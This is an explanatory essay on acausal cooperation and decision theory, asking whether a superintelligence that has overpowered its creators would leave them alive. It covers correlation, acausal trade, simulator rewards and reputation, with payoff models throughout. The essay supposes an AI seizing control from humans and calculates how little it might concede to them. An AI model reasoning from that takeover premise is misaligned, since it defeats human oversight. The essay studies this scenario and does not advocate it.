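# Acausal cooperation and a superintelligence's treatment of its defeated creators

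## What is the claim, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who can neither affect nor contact each other. Philosophers and AI researchers study it as a problem about rational choice. A few have applied it to a case in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, has taken control from the civilisation that built it.

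In rough outline, the AI controls Earth just after the takeover and will soon control the nearby stars. Its goals give humans no weight, as in the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its creators still live on one planet, whose matter the AI could use. But that planet is a tiny part of the reachable universe (all the matter that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to), so the AI would give up very little by sparing it. The AI also cannot rule out that something stronger than itself exists. An alien civilisation may have built a superintelligence a billion years earlier, or may build one later, or the AI's whole world may be a simulation with an operator outside it.

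The claim is that a superintelligence that has defeated its creators serves its own goals better by leaving them alive with some resources, either because its choice is evidence of how stronger entities will treat it or because distant parties would reward it. Below, "restraint" means leaving the creators alive in this way. An AI that spares humans because it cares about them a little doesn't need this reasoning.

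It is easy to confuse what the AI could receive from stronger entities with what its creators receive from the AI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that a successful future civilisation give ten planets to an AI that left its humans one. The AI may use those ten planets for its own goals, such as making paperclips. A larger reward for the AI therefore does not by itself help the creators, since an AI that cares only about its own goals will give them the smallest share that still earns the reward.

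### One game, three decision theories

Whether an agent can have reasons to act that concern beings it will never interact with depends on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. The main theories disagree about how to act in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away and offer both the same choice: send the other a million dollars (cooperate) or take a thousand for itself (defect). No signal can pass between them before they choose.

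| Payoff to the agent, in dollars | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Carlsmith starts with a perfect copy, but a near-copy is closer to what an AI would face. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the copy runs the same decision procedure, and treats the copy's choice as a coin toss if it doesn't. The probability that the copy matches the agent's choice is then 95 per cent.

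Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best expected effects. Its choice doesn't affect the copy, so it uses the same probability that the copy will cooperate when evaluating both acts. With Carlsmith's figure of 1 per cent, cooperating is worth 10,000 dollars and defecting 11,000. Defecting is worth 1,000 dollars more at any other probability too, so the agent defects. The copy very probably defects as well, and each gets 1,000 dollars instead of the million it would have had if both had cooperated.

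Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to pick the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on its choosing that act. If the agent cooperates, its copy has probably cooperated too, so the expected payoff is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 dollars. If it defects, the copy has probably defected too, and the expected payoff is 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 51,000 dollars, so EDT recommends cooperating. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) compares this rule with causal decision theory (CDT). Both add up the value of the outcome in each possible state of the world *s*, weighted by a probability. For an act *a*, EDT uses P(*s* | *a*), the probability of *s* given that the agent chooses *a*. CDT uses P(*s* | do(*a*)), the probability of *s* if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and left everything the act does not cause unchanged.

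The best-known member of the family of logical decision theories (LDT) is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out and defended in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure had a given output, wherever that procedure runs. If the output were "cooperate", the copy would certainly cooperate in the 90 per cent of cases where it runs the same procedure, and would cooperate half the time in the rest. The expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 dollars. For "defect" it is 1,000 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 51,000 dollars. EDT gives the same totals, but it needs only a correlation, whereas FDT needs a shared computation.

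A case that Levinstein and Soares call XOR Blackmail shows the difference. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her a million dollars. An honest and very accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for a thousand dollars. He sends it only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. But whether there are termites doesn't depend on her choice or on any copy of her reasoning, so CDT and FDT agents refuse. By the same logic, an EDT superintelligence might spare its creators merely because doing so would be good news about the cosmos, or it might destroy them if it thought ruthlessness would be better news.

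Some logical theories also include updatelessness, which means that the agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss. On tails, a reliable predictor asks you for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays you 10,000 dollars if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. Once the coin has come up tails, paying gains you nothing, but an updateless agent still pays. A superintelligence that has already won is in a similar position, because a bargain between winners and losers would require it to give something up for the losers after it knows that it won.

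In this comparison the AI's twin is the stronger entity, or a superintelligence elsewhere that reasons as the AI does. The creators are not a player, and their share is what the AI gives up by cooperating. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, complains of a common confusion that LDT agents are friendly to one another in general. One example he gives is the suggestion that a paperclip maximiser would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. The calculation above does not assume general friendliness. An LDT agent cooperates when its own gain depends on the same computation, and it would take everything from a party whose behaviour was not linked to its own in this way.

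### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

The idea that reasoning alike can replace communication, under the name "superrationality", goes back to Douglas Hofstadter's June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He sent twenty friends a letter inviting them to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with a single choice covering all the games. In each game, two cooperators would get 3 dollars each and two defectors 1 dollar each, while a defector facing a cooperator would get 5 dollars and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore collect 57 dollars if all twenty cooperated and 19 dollars if all defected.

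Hofstadter's argument for cooperating starts from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. Similarly, if reasoning determines the right choice in the game, every ideal reasoner will make the same choice, so twenty of them will either all cooperate or all defect. Cooperation pays each player 57 dollars and defection pays each 19, so they all cooperate. Hofstadter called reasoners superrational when each relies on the others to see this and to rely on everyone else in the same way.

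Fourteen of his friends defected and earned 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated earned 15 each. Of the six, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be cheated than cheat, another did not want to appear in print as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. This does not refute an argument about ideal reasoners, but it shows how much the argument depends on the reasoners being ideal, because clever people who had read the same letter disagreed about what reason required. Convinced causal decision theorists would have agreed with one another, but they would all have defected.

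Oesterheld therefore prefers to argue from similarity of decision procedures, which comes in degrees, and he doubts that in practice the similarity will often be as strong as in the thought experiments. The degree of similarity needed depends on the stakes. In Hofstadter's game with two players, an EDT agent should cooperate only if the other player will match its choice with a probability above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In Carlsmith's game, cooperating has to raise the probability that the copy cooperates by only a tenth of a percentage point, because the agent gives up a thousand dollars for a chance at a million. In the AI's case, "correlation" means how much its choosing restraint raises the probability that a stronger entity chooses restraint. The less the AI gives up through restraint compared with what it could gain, the weaker the correlation can be.

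Oesterheld's own contribution was to apply the game to civilisations far apart in the universe. On Earth, he argues, people usually know a good deal about each other, and that knowledge outweighs whatever they could learn from their own choice. He imagines a postal worker who tells a player on her way to the postbox that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Once she believes him, her own cooperation is no longer much evidence that the others will cooperate. Distant civilisations have no such information about each other. Each can sometimes do a great deal for what another values while giving up little itself, and each can take its own willingness to do so as evidence that others are willing too. Later writers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

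### Four routes by which restraint might pay

Correlation with similar agents is the route closest to Hofstadter's. The AI is stronger than its creators but perhaps weaker than some other agent. If it spares its creators, that may be evidence that stronger agents who reason as it does also spare the weak. An agent needs EDT or LDT to act on this correlation. CDT supports cooperation only in some cases. As Oesterheld explains, a CDT agent that expects to be copied tomorrow has reason to commit to cooperating today, because its commitment will cause the copies to cooperate too. This doesn't work with a superintelligence that already exists in another galaxy, because nothing the AI does now played any part in creating it. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of the AI, and a CDT agent could commit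 to cooperating with those.

Acausal trade is more like a contract. Each party models the other and does its part only if it predicts that the other will do the same. For instance, a civilisation that kept control of its AI might give resources to the goals of an AI in another branch, on condition that this AI spares the people it defeated. Each side has to work out what the other wants and whether it would deliver, so similarity alone is not enough. EDT can support such a trade while the AI does not know whether its partner has done its part, because the AI's own cooperation is then evidence of the partner's. Once the AI knows, it still has a reason to do its part only if it follows an updateless policy or is bound by an earlier commitment.

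Reward by simulators works inside a single world. The AI may be living in a simulation whose operators watch how it treats its humans and reward it afterwards in the world outside. CDT is enough for this, because the AI's act causes the reward. With Matolcsi's figures, an AI with linear values (each extra planet is worth as much to it as the last) gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in such a simulation. Giving up the planet is worthwhile if the AI puts the probability of the simulation above one in eleven, assuming the operators keep their word. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 mailing-list message by Rolf Nelson. He accepts that one can equally describe the scheme as an acausal trade between worlds where humanity kept control and worlds where it did not, but finds that people confuse themselves less when they think in terms of simulations. The two descriptions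 are not quite interchangeable, because an AI certain that its world is real would expect no reward from simulators but could still have a partner to trade with.

The remaining route is ordinary reputation. As the AI expands, it might meet another civilisation in, say, a hundred million years, and how it treated its creators could affect how that civilisation treats it. This effect is causal, so an agent can act on it under any of the three theories. Reputation matters here only if the other civilisation can find out what happened and cares about it.

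Correlation and trade are thus the only strictly acausal routes.

### Why expect anyone else to exist?

All four routes assume that other powerful agents exist, or at least that the AI cannot ignore the probability that they do. The most common reason given is the size of the universe. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that allows enough space for many civilisations, including a single infinite universe. On this view, other agents somewhere in the multiverse face nearly the same decision and think about it in nearly the same way. Quantum branching is a second, more specific reason, since the branches would include worlds that shared Earth's history until recently and then diverged. Simulations are a third. Matolcsi argues that if even one successful civilisation ran enough simulations of societies about to build AI, most AIs that seem to have just taken over a planet would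 be in simulations.

These grounds support some routes better than others. An agent in a region from which light will never arrive can serve as a correlated twin or a trading partner, but it can never hear of the AI's reputation. It also cannot deliver anything to the AI's own region, so the AI gains from it only if the AI's goals extend to what happens far away. This is true of a paperclip maximiser that counts paperclips everywhere, but not of an AI that wants only to protect itself. If there are infinitely many agents, the expected values in the calculation may also no longer be well defined. Oesterheld acknowledges this and reasonably expects, but does not prove, that a solution would preserve most conclusions drawn from the finite case.

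### The dispute over logical decision theory

Most writers who take acausal cooperation seriously reject CDT, but academic philosophers on the whole do not. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31 per cent would take both boxes, as CDT requires, 21 per cent would take only the closed one, and 47 per cent gave some other answer. Oesterheld adds that specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) use a new case to argue that EDT is also flawed, and that the philosopher David Lewis was right that EDT agents manage the news irrationally.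 They describe the EDT agent as choosing the act with the best distribution over outcomes, and the CDT agent as doing the same while holding fixed whatever lies outside its control. They grant that, put this way, EDT's rule is not clearly irrational.

LDT has also drawn objections. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, recommended major revisions, and published his criticisms after the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) first objects to the theory's verdicts. In one case, a blackmailer who predicts people very well demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret, and you will never be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane, since the demand has already arrived. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral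 premises.

Schwarz also disputes the argument that FDT agents simply do better. In one of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place stays childless and content. Schwarz thinks that which theory does better depends on the agent's environment and on how one measures success. If he wanted to build an agent that refuses blackmail and cooperates with its twin, he would build a CDT agent with pride and some concern for others. This is sound engineering advice, but it doesn't help creators whose AI has already turned out not to care about them.

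The more serious objection is that the theory may not be well defined. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so it has only one output for a given input. An FDT agent must ask what would happen if that output were different, which means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz knows of no good model for reasoning under such suppositions, and he argues that an agent's probabilities under them would break the usual rules of probability. In their paper accepted by the *Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares concede that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of such suppositions and a measure of how similar two algorithms are, and they leave both to future work.

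The claim depends only partly on which decision theory is right. The arguments from reward by simulators and from reputation do not need logical decision theory (LDT), and the argument from correlation can also work under evidential decision theory (EDT). An AI unsure which theory is right might still lean towards the non-causal ones. Oesterheld cites an argument by Johannes Treutlein that these theories dominate the calculation in a large enough universe, because a choice's bearing on countless distant agents outweighs its local effects. For the creators, the theory that matters is the one the AI actually follows, whether or not philosophers would approve of it.

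The lack of a measure of similarity is a harder problem. The twin's game is easy because the players are near-copies, so one can stipulate a 90 per cent chance that both run the same procedure. There is no such figure for two superintelligences with different goals, each built by a different species that it then defeated. An EDT agent can assign a number to the correlation without a theory of algorithms, but it still needs some basis for that number.

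## Why would sparing the weak be evidence of being spared by the strong?

Each player in a prisoner's dilemma can help the other. The AI can help its creators, but they can give it nothing that it could not take, and it can do nothing for a superintelligence a billion years older than itself. Oesterheld argues that this asymmetry does not matter, because the agents you help need not be the agents whose choices your own choice is evidence about.

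Suppose agents differ in power, and each can help or destroy weaker agents but can do nothing for stronger ones. An agent that has a weaker one at its mercy must decide how to treat it, usually without knowing whether it will one day be at a stronger agent's mercy itself. If these agents think about the decision in similar ways, an AI that decides to spare its creators should raise its estimate of the chance that a stronger agent will spare it. If that increase is worth more to the AI than the resources it gives up, it should spare its creators, even though they can do nothing for it in return.

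Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, worked out this idea before Oesterheld's paper, in *Good and Real* (2006), and called it "subjunctive reciprocity". According to Oesterheld, Drescher saw that superrationality can justify acts that look altruistic, even if the beneficiary does nothing in return. However, Drescher was discussing people on Earth, not distant civilisations.

### A ladder with no way back up

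Oesterheld describes a donation circle in which six players sit in a ring, and each can either add 5 dollars to the next player's account or take 2 dollars for herself. If they play many rounds and each sees what the previous player did, ordinary self-interest can sustain cooperation, because players can answer a defection by defecting in turn until it reaches the player who started it. This is fragile, since a single player who doesn't respond in this way breaks the chain.

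The donation ladder has the same payoffs, but the players stand in a long line and each can help only the next one. Repeating the game doesn't encourage cooperation, because no player can reward or punish the one before her. Cooperation still makes sense if the players don't know their positions and use similar decision procedures. A player probably has a predecessor in the same situation. If she cooperates, her predecessor probably did too and she gets 5 dollars, whereas defecting earns her only 2.

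Oesterheld derives how similar two agents facing the same choice must be for cooperation to make sense. The benefit from the other's cooperation must exceed one's own cost divided by P(C | C) − P(C | D). P(C | C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that I do, and P(C | D) is the probability that it cooperates given that I defect. Their difference is the correlation in the sense used here. If each agent is 80 per cent likely to match the other, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. In the ladder the benefit is 5/2 of the cost, so a player with an 80 per cent match should cooperate, as long as she is fairly sure that she is not first in line.

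One of Oesterheld's examples resembles the AI's case. You lead a civilisation that meets a far more primitive one, and your advisers recommend destroying it and using its resources. Most civilisations hide to some extent, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. Oesterheld thinks you have good reason to reject the advice if the correlation between civilisations is strong enough. But he stipulates that they all followed similar evolutionary paths, which makes a correlation plausible. A superintelligence that has just overpowered its makers doesn't know whether the entities more powerful than itself developed in a similar way.

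### The agent at the top

Players on the ladder lose their reason to cooperate once they know their positions. Player 1 has no predecessor, so her cooperation can't be evidence that anyone will help her, and she defects. Player 2 predicts this, so he expects no help and defects too, as does each player after him. The same backward reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds. If superintelligences knew their ranking, the most powerful would have no reason of this kind to spare anyone, and so neither would the rest.

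The usual reply is that no agent can be sure it is at the top. A superintelligence that has spread for a billion years without meeting a rival may still meet one. Even if it controls everything it can see, it might be inside a simulation, and nothing it observes could rule this out completely. So the uncertainty that supports cooperation on the ladder would never quite disappear. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might even hide partly to preserve this uncertainty, because if all of them displayed their power, the strongest would learn that it had nobody to fear.

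This reply shows only that the probability of something stronger is above zero, but the argument needs that probability to be high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Any entity that could one day hold power over the AI is also stronger than the AI, and on average has better grounds for thinking that nothing is stronger than itself. An entity that has already absorbed a thousand rivals may reason as the AI does, but assign a much lower probability to meeting a superior and conclude that restraint is not worthwhile. The AI can foresee this, which weakens its own reason for restraint. Restraint then breaks down gradually instead of all at once, unless entities at every level still seriously doubt that they are the strongest, or the strong committed themselves to restraint before they learned their rank.

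Oesterheld mentions that players could also avoid the problem by not thinking about the chain at all. A player with a two-digit number might simply assume that her predecessor will choose as she does. This may work for people, but a superintelligence is unlikely to overlook an argument that a human reader finds within a minute.

### How strong must the correlation be?

A simple illustrative model shows what the argument requires. The AI has resources *R*, and the policy it is considering is to grant a share *s* of one's resources to those one has defeated. With probability *q*, a stronger entity with resources *V* later takes power over the AI. The AI then loses its own resources whether or not it gave some away earlier, so having done so leaves it no worse off. The correlation *r* is how much the AI's choosing this policy raises the probability that the stronger entity follows it too.

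Take an AI with linear values. Restraint costs it *sR* if nobody stronger turns up, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*sR*. If someone does turn up, restraint raises the AI's chance of receiving *sV* by *r*, so the expected gain is *qrsV*. The gain exceeds the cost when

*r* > (1 − *q*)*R* / (*qV*).

| Probability of a stronger entity, *q* | Its resources, *V* | The AI's values | Correlation needed |
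|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10*R* | linear | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1000*R* | linear | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 10*R* | linear | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | *R* | linear | 9 (impossible) |
| 0.1 | *R* | square root, *s* = one millionth | about 0.0045 |

The share *s* does not appear in the condition for linear values because an AI that gives up a millionth also stands to receive only a millionth, and the two reductions cancel. The condition depends on how likely a stronger entity is and how much richer it would be. This weakens the most intuitive reason for optimism, that an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth because Earth is such a small part of the reachable universe.

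A high ratio *V*/*R* can be misleading. Suppose the stronger entity became a thousand times richer than the AI by overpowering a thousand AIs of the same size, and it divides the share *s* among them all. Each then gets *sR*, as if *V* were equal to *R*, and the correlation needed rises from 0.009 back to 9, which is impossible. The same problem arises if the common policy is to leave the defeated their home planet instead of a fixed share. The AI would give up one planet for a chance of keeping one, and with linear values this can be worthwhile only if it thinks a stronger entity will probably come. The favourable rows of the table therefore apply only to a conqueror that is rich relative to the number of agents it has to spare and gives in proportion to its wealth.

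Diminishing returns change the result because a small share of resources matters much more to an agent with nothing than to a rich one. Suppose the AI's utility is the square root of its resources, so that it needs four times as much to be twice as well off. Giving up a millionth of *R* lowers its utility by about half a millionth. With *q* = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.0000005, or 0.00000045, in units of the utility of owning all of *R*. Receiving a millionth of *V* when it would otherwise have nothing gives it a thousandth of that utility, so the expected gain is 0.1 × *r* × 0.001. The two are equal at *r* = 0.0045. With linear values, even a perfect correlation would not make the gain as large as the loss at these odds.

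This only works if the returns diminish locally, as they would for an AI that wants a comfortable reserve for itself. It doesn't work for an AI with diminishing returns on the total number of paperclips in the universe, because paperclips elsewhere already account for the first, most valuable units, so the AI would value local gains and losses almost linearly.

Even with diminishing returns, the creators may still get little. If the AI can choose what share to give them, and a correlated stronger entity would choose the same share, the best share for an AI with square-root utility is roughly (*qr*/(1 − *q*))² × *V*/*R*. With *q* = 0.1 and *V* = *R*, the share is about one part in 8,100 if the correlation is 0.1, and a hundred times smaller, about one part in 810,000, if the correlation is 0.01.

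Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds a similar pattern in a more general model. Two types of agent with different goals can each invest in the other's goals, and both have diminishing returns. If utility is the square root of resources, then as each type grows less confident that the other exists, the gains from cooperating shrink roughly with the square of that confidence. Treutlein follows Stuart Armstrong in calling this a "double decrease", because a less confident agent gives less and also expects less back. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains fall more slowly.

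### Does a large universe make up for a weak correlation?

Oesterheld does not worry much about weak correlations because he expects there to be so many agents. Suppose 99.99 per cent of them do not correlate with you at all, and your cooperation raises each remaining agent's chance of cooperating by only one percentage point. If a billion agents remain, you can still expect ten million additional cooperators.

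An AI worried about its own survival can't use this reasoning, since at most a few entities will ever hold power over it. The ten million matter to an AI that values paperclips everywhere, because some of them will have power over other paperclip maximisers. But a universe this large also contains near-copies of the AI, and if it gives something up, they probably do too.

Treutlein's model includes both effects. It contains *n* agents in separate regions, each with a type that describes its values and situation. When *n* is large, what an agent does for itself in its own region becomes negligible next to what everyone else does. An agent of a given type gains from a compromise if the benefits it expects from other types, weighted by how common it believes they are, exceed the losses from its own type's concessions, weighted by how common it believes its own type is. The number *n* multiplies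 both sides and cancels. A large universe therefore makes it more likely that correlated agents exist, but it doesn't make this condition easier to meet. The condition is easier to meet only if agents who could help the AI's goals are more common than agents like the AI, or can do more for those goals than the AI gives up.

Treutlein also describes a possible equilibrium among agents who treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of others. He adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibrium", a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each agent's action has the highest expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, as does any outcome that leaves everyone better off than an ordinary equilibrium in which agents ignore such dependence. Mutual defection also qualifies if the agents regard their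 choices as independent. General restraint is therefore one of many possible equilibria among superintelligences, and the equilibrium concept doesn't explain why their choices would be correlated.

### Would a very different mind choose alike?

There is a reasonable case that the correlation is at least positive. Oesterheld asks you to imagine expecting 0.1 per cent of the evolved agents who have considered the argument to cooperate, then learning that one of them, picked at random, does. You would presumably raise your estimate a little. Lowering it would make sense only if you thought agents tend to do the opposite of one another.

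In a large group, agents' choices can't be strongly negatively correlated on average. If each of *n* agents either cooperates (1) or defects (0), the variance of any one choice is at most 1/4. Because the variance of the total can't be negative, the average covariance between pairs can't be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero for large *n*, but it can be as high as 1/4. An agent with no reason to think itself unusual should therefore not expect much negative correlation between its choice and those of others.

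The correlation may be positive but small, however. Oesterheld expects some correlation between agents with different goals because a decision theory does not dictate values. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants art could both follow EDT. This argument relies heavily on the agents' similar methods of reasoning. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld allows that human minds may correlate much less with AIs than with other evolved minds. Finnveden agrees in *Implications of ECL* and adds that humans and AIs also face different decisions. The AI here, though, wants to know about its correlation with another superintelligence, and two AIs built on the same explicit decision theory might correlate better than two people do. But the stronger entity could also be an AI that shares its makers' values and never overthrew them, in which case it would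 have developed in a very different situation, even if it reasoned in much the same way.

Differences in values may also weaken the link. Finnveden considers people who want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He guesses that his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, but he stresses how uncertain this is. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more pessimistic. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values, and he thinks his doubts about ECL probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

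This objection is especially damaging to the ranking argument. A paperclip maximiser has little to fear from a stronger paperclip maximiser, since the paperclips will get made either way. It needs mercy only from entities with other goals, and its choice would give it the least evidence about how those entities will act. If the AI's choice raised the probability of restraint by 0.5 among entities that share its goals, and by a tenth of that among the rest, then *r* would be 0.05. In the linear cases above, this is enough if the stronger entity has a thousand times the AI's resources, but not if it has ten times as much, even with a 50% chance that it arrives. Finnveden's tenth is a guess about humans, so the calculation only shows how sensitive the result is to a figure that nobody can yet estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosted some of this research, no longer counts the subject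 among its priorities, according to its *Overview*.

### "Spares the weak" or "takes what it can"?

The AI's act can be described in more than one way, and the correlation depends on which description also fits the stronger entity's choice. Oesterheld approaches this by considering the reasons for an act. If you see Anna bandage her wounded right arm, you expect Bob, whose left arm is wounded, to bandage his own left arm, not his right arm or Anna's. You know the bandage is meant to stop the bleeding, so you can infer which features of her case carry over to his. In general, an act done only for a particular reason is no evidence of what agents who do not know or care about that reason will do.

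An AI that spares its creators because of the ranking argument therefore gets evidence only about entities that find that argument persuasive, not about a stronger entity that follows CDT or has never considered the matter. If a tenth of potential conquerors accept such reasoning, and the AI's choice is evidence that raises the probability of restraint by 30 percentage points for each of them, then *r* is 0.03 overall.

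The AI might also try to draw the line where it suits itself, by adopting the rule "spare other superintelligences, but take everything from biological species" and hoping that its conqueror does the same. Oesterheld parodies this move with a player named Dennis, who tries to make it rational for everyone to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. It fails because the other players have the same selfish reason to make exceptions for themselves. Similarly, an entity far more powerful than the AI could draw the line just below itself and exclude the AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the name Dennis is irrelevant to the game, while a line between superintelligences and species might have a purpose. Other superintelligences can understand the bargain and keep to it, and perhaps their creators cannot. If stronger entities would also find this line natural, the AI can use it without weakening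 its own claim to mercy.

By the time the AI considers restraint, it has already overpowered its creators and knows this. At best, it can still be an agent that takes control and then leaves something behind. So the most it can infer is that a stronger entity might likewise overpower it and leave it a remnant.

Another difficulty comes from ECL itself, which in its standard form recommends that an agent act to benefit the values of correlated agents. Finnveden accepts that an AI persuaded by this might treat humanity better, for example by giving it a utopia the size of a solar system. But he says this requires some distant actors who specifically value preserving civilisations that have not yet built advanced AI, and value it above other uses of the same resources. If no such actors exist, the AI should spend the resources on whatever distant cooperators do want, and it can take its doing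 so as evidence that they are doing something for the paperclips it values.

The ranking argument avoids that requirement by assuming that the agents' shared policy is to spare the weak. But the powerful could instead share a policy of serving one another's goals. Following it would give the AI the same kind of evidence that it will benefit, while its creators would get nothing. Treutlein shows that a compromise among all parties can sometimes be unstable because a smaller group would do better on its own. Defeated creators contribute no resources to a compromise, so a group of superintelligences would lose nothing material by leaving them out. To favor sparing them, the AI would need some reason to think that stronger entities will find "spare those you have defeated" a more natural policy than "cooperate with those who can contribute". An AI that mainly fears defeat has one such reason,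 because after losing everything it would have nothing to contribute either.

### What happens as the AI learns more?

In Oesterheld's example, a postal worker tells a player how the others will vote, so the player's own choice is no longer evidence about theirs. A superintelligence's research could have the same effect on its own choice. It could model how intelligent life develops on other planets, simulate the AIs that such species build, and count how many spare their creators.

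A toy calculation shows how quickly the correlation can shrink. Suppose the AI initially regards every possible fraction of superintelligences that show restraint as equally likely, and treats its own choice as one more case from the same population. If it chooses restraint, its probability that the next superintelligence will do so becomes 2/3, and if it takes everything, 1/3. The correlation is the difference between these, 1/3. If it has already observed *n* other cases, the correlation is 1/(*n* + 3). After about 110 reliable observations this falls below 0.009, the lowest of the thresholds for linear values in the table. After a million, the AI learns practically nothing about other superintelligences from its own choice.

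People seem to behave a little like this. Oesterheld cites a 1992 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which some participants learned the other player's choice before making their own. The defection rate was 97 per cent among those told that the other player had defected, 84 per cent among those told that the other had cooperated, and only 63 per cent among those told nothing. This fits the view that people take their own choice as a sign of what the other will do, although the standard explanation is that they are reasoning badly.

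Finnveden makes the general point that agents who follow EDT can influence only what they have not yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their influence. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a collection of common objections and answers, note that in acausal trade it helps to know a lot about one's partner and to check that the partner is cooperating, whereas under ECL checking is unnecessary and knowing more seems to do harm. They suspect that the two cases involve learning different kinds of things, but say they can't yet explain the difference with confidence. Oesterheld replies that an AI will probably think about superrationality before it can survey the behaviour of others, and should bind itself then.

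The AI's knowledge of itself has a different effect. Oesterheld discusses a made-up gene that both makes people chew gum and gives them throat abscesses, although gum actually protects the throat. If you decide whether to chew by applying EDT to the published studies, you know why you are deciding as you do. Your decision is then little evidence about whether you have the gene, much as wet grass is no evidence of rain once you know that the sprinkler was on. EDT therefore need not advise against chewing, even though chewing is generally a sign of the gene.

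If the AI discovers that it leans towards mercy because of an accident of its training, its mercy is no evidence about strangers whose training had no such accident. A correlation that rests on similar reasoning is more robust, because the AI could read every line of its own code and still not know what its deliberation will conclude, just as someone can know the rules of arithmetic without having worked out a particular sum. Until it knows the answer, reaching it is still evidence about others working on the same problem.

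### Is the AI only managing the news?

Sparing the weak because it is evidence of being spared can look like self-deception. If David Lewis was right that agents who follow evidential decision theory manage the news, an AI that spares its creators is like someone who avoids the doctor so as not to receive a diagnosis. On this view, the AI's restraint makes its forecast more pleasant without changing what the stronger entity will do.

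Lewis appealed to Newcomb's problem, but Isaacs and Levinstein think it doesn't prove his point, since FDT gives the same advice as EDT there without any concern for news. So they construct a case in which only EDT goes wrong.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and let him go if it landed heads. First, he sits through two rounds in which a light flashes, and they erase his memory between rounds. The light is red with 90 per cent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay a dollar to rig the light to flash red in any later round. He now sees red, and he knows that he makes the same choice every time he does.

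If he does not pay, the red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he is the kind of person who pays, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself in the first, so red is weaker evidence of torture. He might also have seen green first and then red, in which case the two signals cancel and the chance of torture is 50 per cent. His overall estimate if he pays is therefore between 50 and 90 per cent, which is lower than if he does not, so under EDT he should pay. But the coin has already landed and paying only blurs the signal, so under both CDT and FDT he should keep his money.

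Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the result depends on a disputed question, how to update one's beliefs when one may have lost one's memory. On one view, paying doesn't improve John's estimate at all. Even so, the case suggests a useful test for the AI: whether the stronger entity's choice depends on the AI's current reasoning or the two merely have a common cause.

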